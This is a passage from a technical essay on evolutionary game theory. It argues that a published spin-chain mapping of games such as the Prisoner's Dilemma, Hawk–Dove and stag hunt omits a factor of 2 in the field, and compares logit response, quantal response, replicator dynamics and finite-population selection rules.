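Blume's result follows from comparing two arrangements that differ in one player's choice. At β = 5, a player who reconsiders while facing a defector defects with probability 92.4%, or odds of 12.2 to 1. The potential is 0.5 higher if the player defects, so the Boltzmann weight of that arrangement is also exp(5 × 0.5) = 12.2 times as large. With these weights, switches from one arrangement to the other happen as often as switches back. The same balance holds for every such pair, and since any arrangement can eventually lead to any other, no other distribution is stable.

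Szabó and Borsos (2015), in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, list other rules that lead to the same distribution, including one where players accept every improvement and sometimes accept a loss. But the probability of a mistake has to depend in the right way on how much payoff the player loses. Blume and Durlauf warn that the Boltzmann distribution no longer applies to players who interact only with neighbours if they make mistakes at a fixed rate, however large the loss.

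### Counting the neighbours

On a ring, each player plays the game with two neighbours. Adding up the two payoffs, and leaving out the terms that the player can't affect, gives

J·sᵢ·(sᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ₊₁) + 2h·sᵢ.

The potential of the whole ring is therefore

J × (sum of sᵢ·sᵢ₊₁ over all neighbouring pairs) + 2h × (sum of sᵢ over all players).

If one player switches from the second strategy to the first, the player's payoff and the potential both change by 2J·(sᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ₊₁) + 4h. The mapping uses the same expression as the potential but with h in place of 2h, so its value changes by 2J·(sᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ₊₁) + 2h, which does not equal the change in the player's payoff.

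Szabó and Borsos give the general rule that, on a lattice where every player has z neighbours, the field is z times its value in the two-player game. On a ring, z is 2, so the field is twice the two-player value.

If J = 0, the missing factor only rescales β, but otherwise no choice of β can make up for it, because β multiplies both terms and leaves their ratio unchanged.

If players instead care about their average payoff per game, the ring has coupling J/2 and field h, as Blume and Durlauf find for a circle. Relative to the coupling, the field is again twice as large as in the mapping.

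The calculation is easy to repeat for the Prisoner's Dilemma above at β = 5. The formula for m needs sinh(β × field) and exp(−4βJ), and the latter is exp(7.5), or 1,808. With the mapping's field of −0.625, sinh(−3.125) is −11.4, so

m = −11.4/√(11.4² + 1,808) = −0.26,

and 37% of players cooperate. With the field of −1.25, sinh(−6.25) is −259, so

m = −259/√(259² + 1,808) = −0.987,

and the share of cooperators is 0.7%.

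Part of this drop is due to scale, because adding two payoffs doubles what each player has at stake. Averaging the payoffs instead removes that effect and gives a share of 6.6%, still less than a fifth of the mapping's figure. The table gives the share of players who use the first strategy, which is Hawk in Hawk–Dove and the cooperative choice in the other games.

| Game | β | Mapping (J, h) | Both neighbours, summed (J, 2h) | Both neighbours, averaged (J/2, h) | One neighbour |
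|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (r = 1, K = 4) | 1 | 27% | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (d = 1) | 1 | 28% | 10% | 23% | 23% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (d = 0.5) | 5 | 37% | 0.7% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Hawk–Dove (v = 3, w = 4) | 1 | 53.5% | 57.9% | 59.4% | 56.6% |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 1.6% | 0.3% | 9.2% | 15% |

In Hawk–Dove, the mapping's result differs from the other figures by only a few percentage points. A gap that small is hard to see on a graph, which may be why the problem did not show up in simulations of this game.

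The last column applies the one-neighbour rule from the simulations to a ring, where every player uses the neighbour on the same side, so influence runs one way. Blume and Durlauf show that a potential exists only if any two players influence each other equally strongly (after weighting by their payoff sensitivities), so this ring has no potential unless J = 0.

Two players who face only each other and revise in turn end up with exactly the same shares as this one-sided ring, so the last column also applies to the two-player game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these shares are almost the same as those for the infinite ring with averaged payoffs (at d = 0.5, 7.1% for two players and 6.6% for the infinite ring). When both cases include noise and the field is weighted correctly, going from two players to infinitely many adds no cooperation in this game.

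### What happens when the noise vanishes

As β grows, Boltzmann weights concentrate on the arrangement with the highest potential. That arrangement must be a Nash equilibrium, since any switch that benefited a player would raise the potential. A correctly weighted ring therefore approaches a Nash equilibrium, though it isn't in one at any finite β.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma this equilibrium is universal defection, whatever the exact payoffs. *Social dilemmas in multistrategy evolutionary potential games* (Szabó and Bunth, 2018) gives the potential of a pair in terms of payoffs: *a* for two cooperators, *c* for a mixed pair and *c* − *b* + *d* for two defectors. Because *a* < *c* and *b* < *d*, two defectors always have the highest potential. With *d* = 0.5, the three values are 3, 5 and 5.5, which differ by the same amounts as the potentials in the earlier table.

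Sarkar and Benjamin start from two spins and add up their separate energies. Each spin's energy contains the term −J·s₁·s₂, so the sum counts the coupling twice but each player's field only once:

E = −2J·s₁·s₂ − h·(s₁ + s₂).

The paper states that minimizing the total energy is equivalent to maximizing each player's payoff. This is false for d = 0.5, where the energy is −0.5 for two defectors but −0.75 for a mixed pair. The total is therefore lowest when one player cooperates, although that player would gain 0.5 by defecting.

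The same thing happens on the mapping's chain. Its energy per player is −0.25 if everybody defects and −0.375 if cooperators and defectors alternate, so the share of cooperators tends to one half as noise vanishes. Every cooperator then has two defectors as neighbours and would gain 1 in total by defecting. Half of the players are cooperating even though it is never the better choice, so the arrangement is not a Nash equilibrium.

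The limit depends on how the two losses from cooperating compare. The mapping tends to half cooperators whenever

c − a > 3(d − b),

meaning that cooperating costs a player more than three times as much against a cooperator as against a defector. With a = 3, b = 0 and c = 5, this happens when d is below 2/3. Exactly on the boundary, the limit is 28% cooperators. Raising the temptation c from 5 to 6 with d = 1 also puts the game on the boundary, which explains the puzzling 28% that the formula gives for that case at β = 5.

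With field 2h, the corresponding condition is b > d, which no Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies.

Benjamin and Dash say that everybody defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma at zero noise. But they allow any temptation of 5 or more, and when it is above 6 and the other payoffs have their standard values, their formula gives half cooperators. Ralegankar also derives universal defection from the mapping, but assumes that J is positive, whereas J is −0.25 in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

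The mapping's result is exact for logit players in a different game. Keeping J = −0.375 but halving h to −0.3125 gives a two-player game where cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's payoff by 1.375 against a cooperator and raises it by 0.125 against a defector. These are the incentives of Chicken, not the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in Chicken neighbours make opposite choices, as one would expect.

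The mapping is also closely related to aggregate selection, which weights whole populations by their total payoff. If each player on the ring collects only from the game with the right-hand neighbour, the mapping is aggregate selection applied to an adjusted payoff table, in which each column's average has been subtracted. With d = 0.5, two defectors get 0.25 each in that table, while a mixed pair gets −0.25 and 1. The mapping favours the mixed pair because its total is higher, 0.75 against 0.5.

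Adami and Hintze had rejected total payoff as a guide to what selfish players do. Aggregate selection predicts so much cooperation in the original Prisoner's Dilemma because cooperators benefit others. Subtracting the column averages removes that benefit, but it does not turn a total into an individual incentive. *Statistical mechanics of spatial evolutionary games* (Miekisz, 2002) sets out to examine this difference between games and magnets, in which players maximize their own payoffs whereas particles minimize the energy of their interaction.

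### Do published arguments support the mapping's field?

Benjamin and Dash defend the mapping because it preserves the Nash equilibrium of the two-player game. Subtracting the column averages does preserve it, but they then carry J and h over to the infinite chain without checking that a player's gain on the chain still matches the change in energy.

The argument in *Quantum Nash equilibrium in the thermodynamic limit* that the two-site table is part of the N-site model does not provide this check. The two-site model is a ring of two players, each both the left and right neighbour of the other, so the coupling appears twice. But each player would then also play the game twice, so the field should appear twice for each player.

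Ralegankar comes closest to the right test, since he treats the mapping as a special case of potential games and cites Blume's result. But his potential contains 2J where it should contain J. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with d = 1, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. The potential should change by the same amounts, but Ralegankar's changes by 2.5 and 0.5.

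A result from economics might seem to support the mapping more strongly. In *The Exact Solution of Spatial Logit Response Games*, Konno and Ioannides place logit players on a ring and solve the model with a transfer matrix. Their formula is identical to the mapping's once the terms are rearranged. They don't cite the papers by Benjamin and Sarkar, so the agreement looks like independent confirmation.

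The outcome of the mapping is not a Nash equilibrium, because the formula Konno and Ioannides print for the long-run distribution does not fit the rule they start from. Their players add up payoffs from both neighbours, so the choice probabilities contain the field twice. The formula contains it only once, and the step that should prove the balance between switches fails.

The discrepancy is large in the Prisoner's Dilemma with d = 0.5. At β = 5, a player between two defectors loses 1 in total by cooperating under the paper's rule, so the odds of cooperating are exp(−5), or about 1 to 148. In the paper's long-run distribution, the same player's odds are exp(1.25), or about 3.5 to 1 in favour of cooperating. Replacing (a + b − c − d)/4 with (a + b − c − d)/2 throughout the solution corrects the discrepancy.

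Konno and Ioannides also conclude that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma disappears as β grows. This is correct, but they derive it only for the version where a cooperator gives up K so that the other player gains B. In that version J = 0, so the error can't change the limit, but it does change the fraction of cooperators at finite β. With K = 1 and β = 1, the printed formula gives 27% cooperators and the corrected one gives 12%.

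Other work on the ring is limited as a test in the same way. *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty, 2026) simulates 100 players who play this version of the game with both neighbours. When players revise alone and always choose a best reply, every run ends in universal defection. That agrees with the theory, but the mapping gives the same limit when J = 0. Only a Prisoner's Dilemma with a sufficiently negative J can distinguish the mapping from the theory.

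### How this differs from quantal response equilibrium

Game theorists have a standard way to add noise to the Nash equilibrium itself. In a quantal response equilibrium, a concept due to Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, each player makes a noisy choice against the probabilities with which the others act, and everybody's probabilities have to be consistent. For a symmetric two-player game with logit noise, the condition is

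m = tanh(β(J·m + h)).

The magnetization appears on both sides because players respond to behaviour that their own responses create. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with d = 0.5 and β = 5, the solution is m = −0.895, which corresponds to about 5% cooperators.

On the logit ring, players respond to their neighbours' current choices. Neighbours' choices are therefore correlated, whereas in a quantal response equilibrium they are independent. Blume and Durlauf call the joint distribution on such a network a "Gibbs equilibrium".

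The two concepts can allow different numbers of outcomes. In the stag hunt at β = 5, the equation for m has three solutions, in which almost none, 83% and 99% of players hunt stag. An infinite ring of logit players has only one long-run distribution, in which almost everybody hunts hare. The ring therefore selects one of the game's equilibria, whereas the quantal response condition does not determine which one occurs.

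### Why the ring selects the risk-dominant strategy

A theory of equilibrium selection is meant to explain which equilibrium players will reach when a game has several, as the stag hunt does. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as one criterion. In the stag hunt, the risk-dominant choice is hare, which has the higher expected payoff against an opponent equally likely to choose stag or hare.

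The potential leads to the same choice. Szabó and Bunth's expressions give a potential of 4 for two stag hunters, 3 for a mixed pair and 6 for two hare hunters. If one hunter switches from either matching outcome, the potential falls, so both outcomes are equilibria. Mutual hare hunting has the higher potential, although it pays each hunter 3 instead of 4.

In any symmetric game, the potential of two players using the first strategy minus that of two players using the second is

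a − (c − b + d) = a + b − c − d = 4h.

The sign of h therefore determines which of the two has the higher potential, just as it determines which strategy is risk-dominant.

The missing factor of 2 doesn't change the sign of h, so the mapping always gives the correct majority strategy at finite β. When players want to match (J > 0), it also gives the correct limit, because all players end up with the risk-dominant strategy under either field. Konno and Ioannides prove a result of this kind for coordination games, and their error does not affect it: if the equilibrium that is better for both players is not risk-dominant, the probability of playing it falls to zero as β grows.

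When players want to differ, as in Hawk–Dove, the sign of h does not determine the limit. With v = 1 and w = 4, Dove is risk-dominant, but the potential per player is 1 if hawks and doves alternate, 2/3 if two doves separate each hawk from the next, and 0 if everybody plays Dove. As noise vanishes, the ring therefore approaches the alternating pattern, in which half of the players are hawks.

Hare can also be selected in the stag hunt without noise. In *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, Blume (1993) studies players on a grid who revise in random order and always choose the best reply to their neighbours. He shows that the risk-dominant strategy can spread from a small cluster. His argument is easiest to follow on a ring.

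Suppose two adjacent players hunt hare and everybody else hunts stag. Each of the two has one neighbour of each kind, so hare earns 6 from the two games and stag would earn 4. Neither ever switches. The stag hunters next to them face the same comparison and change to hare when their turn comes, and so do the players beyond them. A single hare hunter has two stag-hunting neighbours, so hare earns 6 and stag would earn 8. If this player revises before either neighbour, it changes to stag and hare hunting dies out. If a neighbour revises first, that neighbour changes to hare and the pair starts to spread. The chance that hare takes over from one player is therefore two thirds.

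An infinite ring that starts with random choices contains infinitely many such pairs, so hare eventually takes over even if no player makes a mistake. The argument relies on players having only a few neighbours, because a small cluster then makes up a large share of the neighbours of the players at its edge. If everyone responded to the whole population instead, stag hunting would persist whenever more than three quarters of players started with stag.

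## What does replicator dynamics predict for the same games?

Biologists usually study well-mixed populations with replicator dynamics, an equation published by Taylor and Jonker in 1978 that describes how the share of each strategy changes over time. In this model, individuals inherit or copy their strategies rather than working out a best reply, and strategies that earn more than the average become more common. Because replicator dynamics is the standard account of natural selection in games, it is a natural benchmark for the calculation that Adami and Hintze called Darwinian.

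### From payoffs to growth rates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the equation from a model with generations. Individuals leave offspring in proportion to their fitness, which is their payoff plus a baseline unrelated to the game. A strategy's share in the next generation is therefore its present share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. For example, if half the population cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a = 3, b = 0, c = 5, d = 1 and a baseline of 10, cooperators earn 1.5 and defectors 3. Their fitnesses are 11.5 and 13, and the average is 12.25, so the share of cooperators falls from 50% to 46.9% in one generation.

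If each generation brings only a small change, a differential equation describes the process well. The standard version leaves out the division by average fitness, which affects only the speed. With x for the share of players using the first strategy, it is

dx/dt = x × (payoff of the first strategy − average payoff).

The first strategy earns ax + b(1 − x), the second earns cx + d(1 − x), and the average weights these two payoffs by x and 1 − x. Substituting them gives

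dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x)].

The square bracket is the first strategy's payoff advantage. The factor x(1 − x) is there because strategies spread only by inheritance or copying, so a strategy that nobody uses can't grow.

In terms of the game magnetization, the equation is

dm/dt = (1 − m²)(Jm + h),

with the same coupling and field as in Nash equilibrium mapping. Galam and Walliser's term k, the effect of a player's choice on the other player, drops out. Adding a constant to a column of the payoff table therefore changes nothing. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, point out that this holds for infinite well-mixed populations but not for spatial ones. The Darwinian selection calculation does respond to such constants, which puts it at odds with the standard equation of selection.

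Two signs determine the outcome:

| a − c | b − d | Share of the first strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Rises to 1 | Public goods, r above K/2 |
| Negative | Negative | Falls to 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Negative | Positive | Settles at x* | Hawk–Dove |
| Positive | Negative | Goes to 1 from above x*, to 0 from below | Stag hunt |

Here x* is the share at which both strategies earn the same:

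x* = (b − d)/(b − d + c − a).

The four cases assume fixed payoffs. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (Quetti, Civilini and colleagues, 2025) models payoffs that change with the level of cooperation. A stable mixture can then occur even if the payoffs at that mixture are those of a stag hunt.

### The earlier games in a mixed population

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the bracket is −(1 + x), so cooperation declines from any mixed starting point. If 99% of players cooperate at first, the share falls to 50% after 2.5 units of time and 1% after 6.6. (The unit depends on the scale of the payoffs.) Over the same period, the average payoff falls from 2.99 to 1.03. Selection favours whoever earns more than the others, even when everybody ends up earning less. Lowering d to 0.5 slows the last stage of the decline, but the share of cooperators still goes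 to zero.

The public goods game has a simple exact solution. The gain from providing is always r − K/2, and a population that starts with half providers has a share of

1/(1 + exp(−t(r − K/2)))

at time t. This is the mapping's formula with time in place of β. With r = 1 and K = 4, 27% provide at t = 1 and 0.7% at t = 5, the same figures that the mapping gives for β = 1 and β = 5. In the mapping they are permanent shares, sustained by noise. Under replicator dynamics they are stages on the way to zero.

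In Hawk–Dove the bracket is v − wx, which is zero when the share of hawks is v/w. With w = 4, a population settles at 25% hawks for v = 1 and at 75% for v = 3. If v = 1 and 10% are hawks, a hawk earns 0.6 more than a dove, and at 40% it earns 0.6 less. The settled share is inversely proportional to the injury w, whereas both chain formulas barely change with w. This result conflicts in particular with the Darwinian selection calculation, which tends to 100% hawks as noise vanishes.

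The bracket in the stag hunt is 4x − 3, so stag hunters take over the population if their initial share is above 75% and die out if it is below 75%.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the results of replicator dynamics differ from those of a correctly weighted chain of logit players only because of noise. In Hawk–Dove, mixing also matters, because hawks in a well-mixed population meet each other in proportion to their share, while doves can separate the hawks on a chain. In the stag hunt, a well-mixed population keeps whichever convention prevailed at the start, but hare can spread from a small cluster on an infinite chain.

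### Which outcomes are Nash equilibria?

A population in which a share x uses the first strategy corresponds to a player who chooses that strategy with probability x. Every symmetric Nash equilibrium is then a rest point of the replicator equation, where the shares stay constant, because every strategy in use earns the average payoff.

Not every rest point is a Nash equilibrium. Universal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a rest point because there are no defectors to multiply, but it is not an equilibrium. It is also unstable, because a few defectors would earn more than the cooperators and spread. The same is true of any rest point that isn't an equilibrium, since some absent strategy would do better there. Every stable rest point is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, add that for a wide class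 of such equations, if a population starts with every strategy present and settles at a point, that point is a Nash equilibrium.

Some equilibria are unstable. In the stag hunt, the mixture with 75% stag hunters is an equilibrium, but any deviation from it grows. A strict equilibrium, where a player who deviates alone earns less, is always stable, but an equilibrium where the deviator earns the same may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a game in which two players of the first strategy get 2 each and every other pair gets 1 each. Everybody using the second strategy is an equilibrium. But if x is the share of players using the first, dx/dt is x²(1 − x), which is positive whenever both strategies are in use, so the first strategy spreads.

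John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a stricter condition for biology in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative (the "mutant"), one of two things holds:

- the strategy earns more against itself than the mutant earns against it, or
- the two earn the same against the strategy, but the strategy earns more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself.

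Hawk–Dove requires the second clause of the definition of evolutionary stability. With v = 1 and w = 4, every strategy earns −1/4 against the equilibrium strategy, which chooses Hawk with probability 1/4. But against a mutant who chooses Hawk with probability q, the equilibrium strategy earns 4(q − 1/4)² more than the mutant earns against itself. This difference is positive for every q other than 1/4, so the mutant can't spread.

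Every strict Nash equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, and every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium. In games with two strategies, a rest point attracts all nearby states exactly when it is evolutionarily stable. With three or more strategies, evolutionarily stable rest points still attract all nearby states, but some rest points that do so are not evolutionarily stable, as Adami, Schossau and Hintze note. Standard rock–paper–scissors has no evolutionarily stable strategy.

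Replicator dynamics thus has the link to Nash equilibrium that Sarkar and Benjamin wanted for the mapping. In some games, however, predicting the outcome requires knowing the population's initial mix of strategies.

### Noise in a mixed population

To separate the effect of mixing from the effect of noise, suppose that players in a mixed population revise by logit response. The first strategy's payoff advantage is 2(Jm + h), so a large group of players revising at the same moment would have an average magnetization of tanh(β(Jm + h)). If everyone revises once per unit of time on average,

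dm/dt = tanh(β(Jm + h)) − m.

The rest points satisfy m = tanh(β(Jm + h)), which is also the condition for a quantal response equilibrium between two players. The table gives the share of players using the first strategy (Hawk in Hawk–Dove, the cooperative choice in the other games) at the stable rest points.

| Game | β = 1 | β = 5 | Replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (d = 1) | 23% | 0.6% | 0% |
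| Prisoner's Dilemma (d = 0.5) | 28% | 5% | 0% |
| Hawk–Dove (v = 1, w = 4) | 38% | 29% | 25% |
| Hawk–Dove (v = 3, w = 4) | 62% | 71% | 75% |
| Stag hunt | 6% | below 0.01% or 99% | 0% or 100% |

Noise moves the Hawk–Dove shares towards one half, and they approach v/w as the noise decreases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, noise keeps some cooperators in the population. Their share falls as β increases, even in the case with d = 0.5, where the mapping predicts a rise.

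If J is zero or negative, the equation has only one solution, because its right side never rises with m while its left side always does. Three solutions require βJ above 1 and a field that isn't too strong. In the stag hunt, they appear once β exceeds about 3.6. The middle solution is unstable and marks the share of stag hunters a population needs at the start for stag hunting to last, a threshold that the infinite chain doesn't have. Without noise the threshold is 75%, at β = 5 it is 83%, and near β = 3.6 it meets the upper solution at about 92%. If β is any lower, meaning there is more noise, stag hunting collapses from every starting point.

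### How finite populations come to follow the equation

A real population is finite, and its changes are partly luck. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, showed how the equation emerges from individual events as the population size N grows. In one of their rules, a randomly chosen player looks at another randomly chosen player and adopts that player's strategy with probability

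1/2 + (s/2) × (other's payoff − own payoff)/(largest possible difference),

where s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with half cooperators and s = 1, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 65%, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 35%.

Each switch moves the share of cooperators by 1/N. At this starting point, the share is expected to fall at a rate of 7.5 percentage points per N comparisons, whatever the population size. Chance adds a random change with a standard deviation of about 5 points for 100 players and 0.5 points for 10,000. In the infinite limit, only the expected change remains, and it follows the replicator equation with a different unit of time.

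The other rule Traulsen and colleagues used is the Moran process, a standard model in population genetics. An individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. As the population size N grows, the process approaches the version of the replicator equation that divides by average fitness. They simulated both rules for a Prisoner's Dilemma with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, starting from 10% defectors with s = 0.9. Defectors reach 50% after 7.3 units of time under the standard equation and sooner under the Moran version. The simulations' deviations from each equation, averaged over a million runs, shrank in proportion to 1/N.

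Selection with more complicated strategies can also follow the replicator equation fairly closely. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) simulated 1,024 reproducing players with two strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The paths differed in detail from the equation's, but the same strategy won from both starting points tested.

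A third rule uses the logistic formula from Adami and Hintze's ring simulation, with one change: the strategy a player considers is now that of another player drawn at random. If Δ is the payoff advantage of the first strategy, the infinite limit is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)tanh(βΔ/2).

According to *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024), the various copying rules give equations with the same possible rest points: all cooperators, all defectors, and perhaps a mixture in which both earn the same payoff.

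Noise in copying does not sustain cooperation in an infinite mixed population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with half cooperators and β = 1, a defector who looks at a cooperator mistakenly copies it 18% of the time. Cooperators die out anyway, because defectors win more of these comparisons and there are fewer and fewer cooperators to copy. β is the strength of selection in this rule, as Adami and Hintze interpret it, but the share of cooperators goes to zero at every β above zero. A permanent minority of cooperators, as in the chain forecasts, is possible only if players try strategies regardless of how rare they are, as logit players or mutants do.

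### What the infinite limit hides

Benaïm and Weibull show that, over any fixed length of time, the probability that a finite population strays from the equation's path by more than a given margin falls exponentially as N grows. They also show that a population near a stable state stays there for a time that grows at least exponentially with N.

If players in a finite population only copy one another, a strategy that has died out can't return, so the population eventually becomes uniform. In Hawk–Dove with v = 1 and w = 4, the share of hawks stays at 25% forever under the replicator equation, but in a finite population using the logistic copying rule at β = 1, chance will eventually eliminate one of the strategies, most probably Hawk. The typical time until this happens grows roughly as exp(N/8), where N is the population size, so each additional 100 players makes it about 270,000 times longer.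 Coexistence may be brief in a population of 20, but chance extinction is irrelevant in practice in a population of 1,000.

The infinite limit can also mislead about the direction of change. Traulsen and colleagues studied a game between males and females in which each side's best choice keeps changing with the other's. The standard equation gives cycles that repeat forever. Under the copying rule, any finite population spirals outwards until a strategy is lost. Under the Moran process, populations spiral outwards below a critical size and inwards above it. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, found that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with mutation, the infinite equation settles at a fixed mixture, but chance keeps large finite populations cycling between cooperation and defection.

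### The one-third rule

Chance can also move a population from one strict equilibrium to another, which replicator dynamics rules out. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues asked when selection helps this happen, starting from a single mutant in a Moran process of N players. If the game has no effect on fitness, the mutant's descendants take over with probability 1/N, because every player is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population. Selection favours the replacement if the probability is higher than 1/N.

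For weak selection and a large population, they found that the first strategy, starting from one mutant, meets this test if

a + 2b > c + 2d.

When each strategy is the best reply to itself, this condition is equivalent to x* < 1/3. The mutant strategy must start to outperform the other strategy before it reaches a third of the population.

The fraction 1/3 arises because early stages of the mutants' spread count more than later ones. The mutants can't reach the later stages without getting through the early ones. In the exact formula for the probability that the mutants take over, their payoff advantage with one mutant present appears in N − 1 terms, the advantage with two mutants in N − 2 terms, and so on down to a single term. When selection is weak, these effects add up, with a weight of 1 − x on the advantage when mutants make up a share x of the population. The average share under these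 weights is 1/3. The advantage is linear in x, so its weighted average is positive exactly when the mutants have the higher payoff at x = 1/3.

In the stag hunt, stag becomes the better choice when 75% of players hunt stag. This is far above one third, so selection opposes a lone stag hunter among hare hunters. Hare becomes the better choice once 25% hunt hare, which is below one third, so selection favours hare replacing stag. With N = 100 and s = 0.001, where fitness is 1 − s plus s times the payoff, hare replaces stag with probability 1.02% and stag replaces hare with probability 0.92%, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. Universal stag hunting is evolutionarily stable by the classical definition, but not by the one Nowak and colleagues propose for finite populations, which also requires selection to oppose replacement. Universal hare hunting is stable by both.

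The rule is stricter than risk dominance. A strategy is risk-dominant if its x* is below one half, but selection helps it displace the other strategy only if x* is below one third. If x* lies between those values, selection hinders each strategy from replacing the other, though it hinders the risk-dominant one less.

*Universality of weak selection* (2010) lists several other processes that obey the rule, including the Wright–Fisher process, in which a whole generation reproduces at once. It also discusses exceptions. The relevant condition is weak selection, and what counts as weak depends on population size.

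### Which limit comes first?

Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof showed in *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* (2006) that the one-third rule and the classical definition describe opposite limits of the same process. The one-third rule holds when the product Ns is small and chance outweighs selection. When Ns is large, selection never favours replacing one strict equilibrium with another. By their formula, selection stops favouring the replacement of stag by hare at an Ns of about 6.6. With s = 0.001, selection therefore favours a lone hare hunter in a population of 1,000 but opposes it in a population of 10,000. If N grows while s stays fixed, the probability that hare takes over approaches zero.

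"Infinitely many players" is thus an incomplete description even of a well-mixed population. According to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), letting N grow with everything else fixed gives the replicator equation, but this is not a thermodynamic limit, which would require the strength of selection to change with N.

The prediction also depends on the time horizon. Over any fixed period, a large enough population follows the replicator equation, and its starting point determines the outcome of the stag hunt. If N is fixed and time is unlimited, a population with mutation or other persistent noise visits both conventions repeatedly, and the starting point stops mattering. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, analyzed a finite population as its mutation rate goes to zero. They found that in symmetric games with two strategies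 and two strict equilibria, the population spends almost all of its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Their result follows from counting mutations. In a population of 100 stag hunters, roughly 25 must switch to hare at the same time before hare becomes the better choice. Going back takes about 75 simultaneous switches to stag. If each player mutates with a small probability ε, the chances of these events are roughly proportional to ε²⁵ and ε⁷⁵, so the second becomes negligible compared with the first as ε shrinks.

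When players usually choose a best reply, the long-run prediction is the same whether noise vanishes before or after the population becomes infinite. *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) proves this for a class of rules that includes logit response. In the stag hunt, both orders select hare. At β = 5, a mixed population of logit players in which 99% hunt stag will eventually switch to hare, but each additional 100 players multiplies the typical wait by about 75,000. In a large population, the long-run prediction may therefore be correct even though the switch takes too long for anyone to observe.

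When players copy one another and occasionally mutate, it does matter whether the population becomes infinite before or after the mutation rate goes to zero, and Hawk–Dove shows this best. *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012) describes a result that goes back to Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson. If the population becomes infinite first, it settles at a fraction v/w of hawks. If the mutation rate goes to zero first, the population spends almost all of its time with everybody using the same strategy, because chance eventually eliminates either hawks or doves and the next mutant takes far longer to arrive. In this second case, under the logistic copying rule with w = 4, the population is usually all doves for v = 1 and all hawks for v = 3, although neither state is a Nash equilibrium.

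Sandholm found that the discrepancy disappears if at least one player always plays Hawk and at least one always plays Dove. Each strategy then always has a player to copy, and both orders of limits give v/w. Binmore and Samuelson argue that people in economic life experiment often enough that the large-population limit should be taken first. In biology, mutations can be rare enough that the other order fits better, particularly in small populations, where chance removes a strategy quickly.

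## What changes when players copy successful neighbours?

When players copy one another, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma dies out in a well-mixed population but can take over on a ring. Logit players on the same ring nearly all defect once noise is low, so the layout alone does not explain the difference. The outcome also depends on whether players consider what the other strategy would earn them or look at what their neighbours have earned.

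### Two kinds of rule

Under both logit response and the rule in Adami and Hintze's simulation, a player compares both strategies in their own position, with the neighbours' choices held fixed. Under a copying rule, a player adopts someone else's strategy and is more likely to copy a successful player. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* similarly distinguishes rules based on self-evaluation from rules based on imitation, and notes that they require different information.

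Copying has a biological counterpart, in which an individual dies and a neighbour's offspring replaces it. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* describes the same rule in social terms. A player gives up a strategy and imitates a neighbour with a probability proportional to that neighbour's success. Only rules of this kind are selection in Darwin's sense, because the success of a strategy's users determines how many players use it later.

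The difference between logit response and copying shows up in a short stretch of the ring, with cooperators on the left and defectors on the right:

C C C D D D

Suppose each player plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against both neighbours, with a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, and adds up the two payoffs.

| Player | Current payoff | Payoff with the other strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator away from the border | 6 | 10 |
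| Cooperator at the border | 3 | 6 |
| Defector at the border | 6 | 3 |
| Defector away from the border | 2 | 0 |

A logit player compares the two payoffs in a single row. Defection has the higher payoff in every row, so at β = 1 a cooperator who reconsiders defects with probability 95% at the cluster's border and 98% further inside, and the cluster breaks up in both places.

A copying player compares payoffs in different rows. Suppose the defector at the border copies one of its neighbours, with probabilities proportional to their payoffs. Its neighbours are a cooperator with payoff 3 and a defector with payoff 2, so it becomes a cooperator with probability 60%. If the cooperator at the border does the same, its neighbours are a cooperator and a defector with payoff 6 each, so it becomes a defector with probability 50%. The border therefore moves in favour of cooperation more often than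 against it. Players away from the border can't change, because both of their neighbours share their strategy.

### Selection on a ring

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary games on cycles*, solved this problem exactly for three rules:

- **Death–birth:** a randomly chosen player dies, and its two neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness.
- **Birth–death:** a player reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and the offspring replaces a randomly chosen neighbour.
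- **Imitation:** a randomly chosen player either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, in proportion to the fitness of all three.

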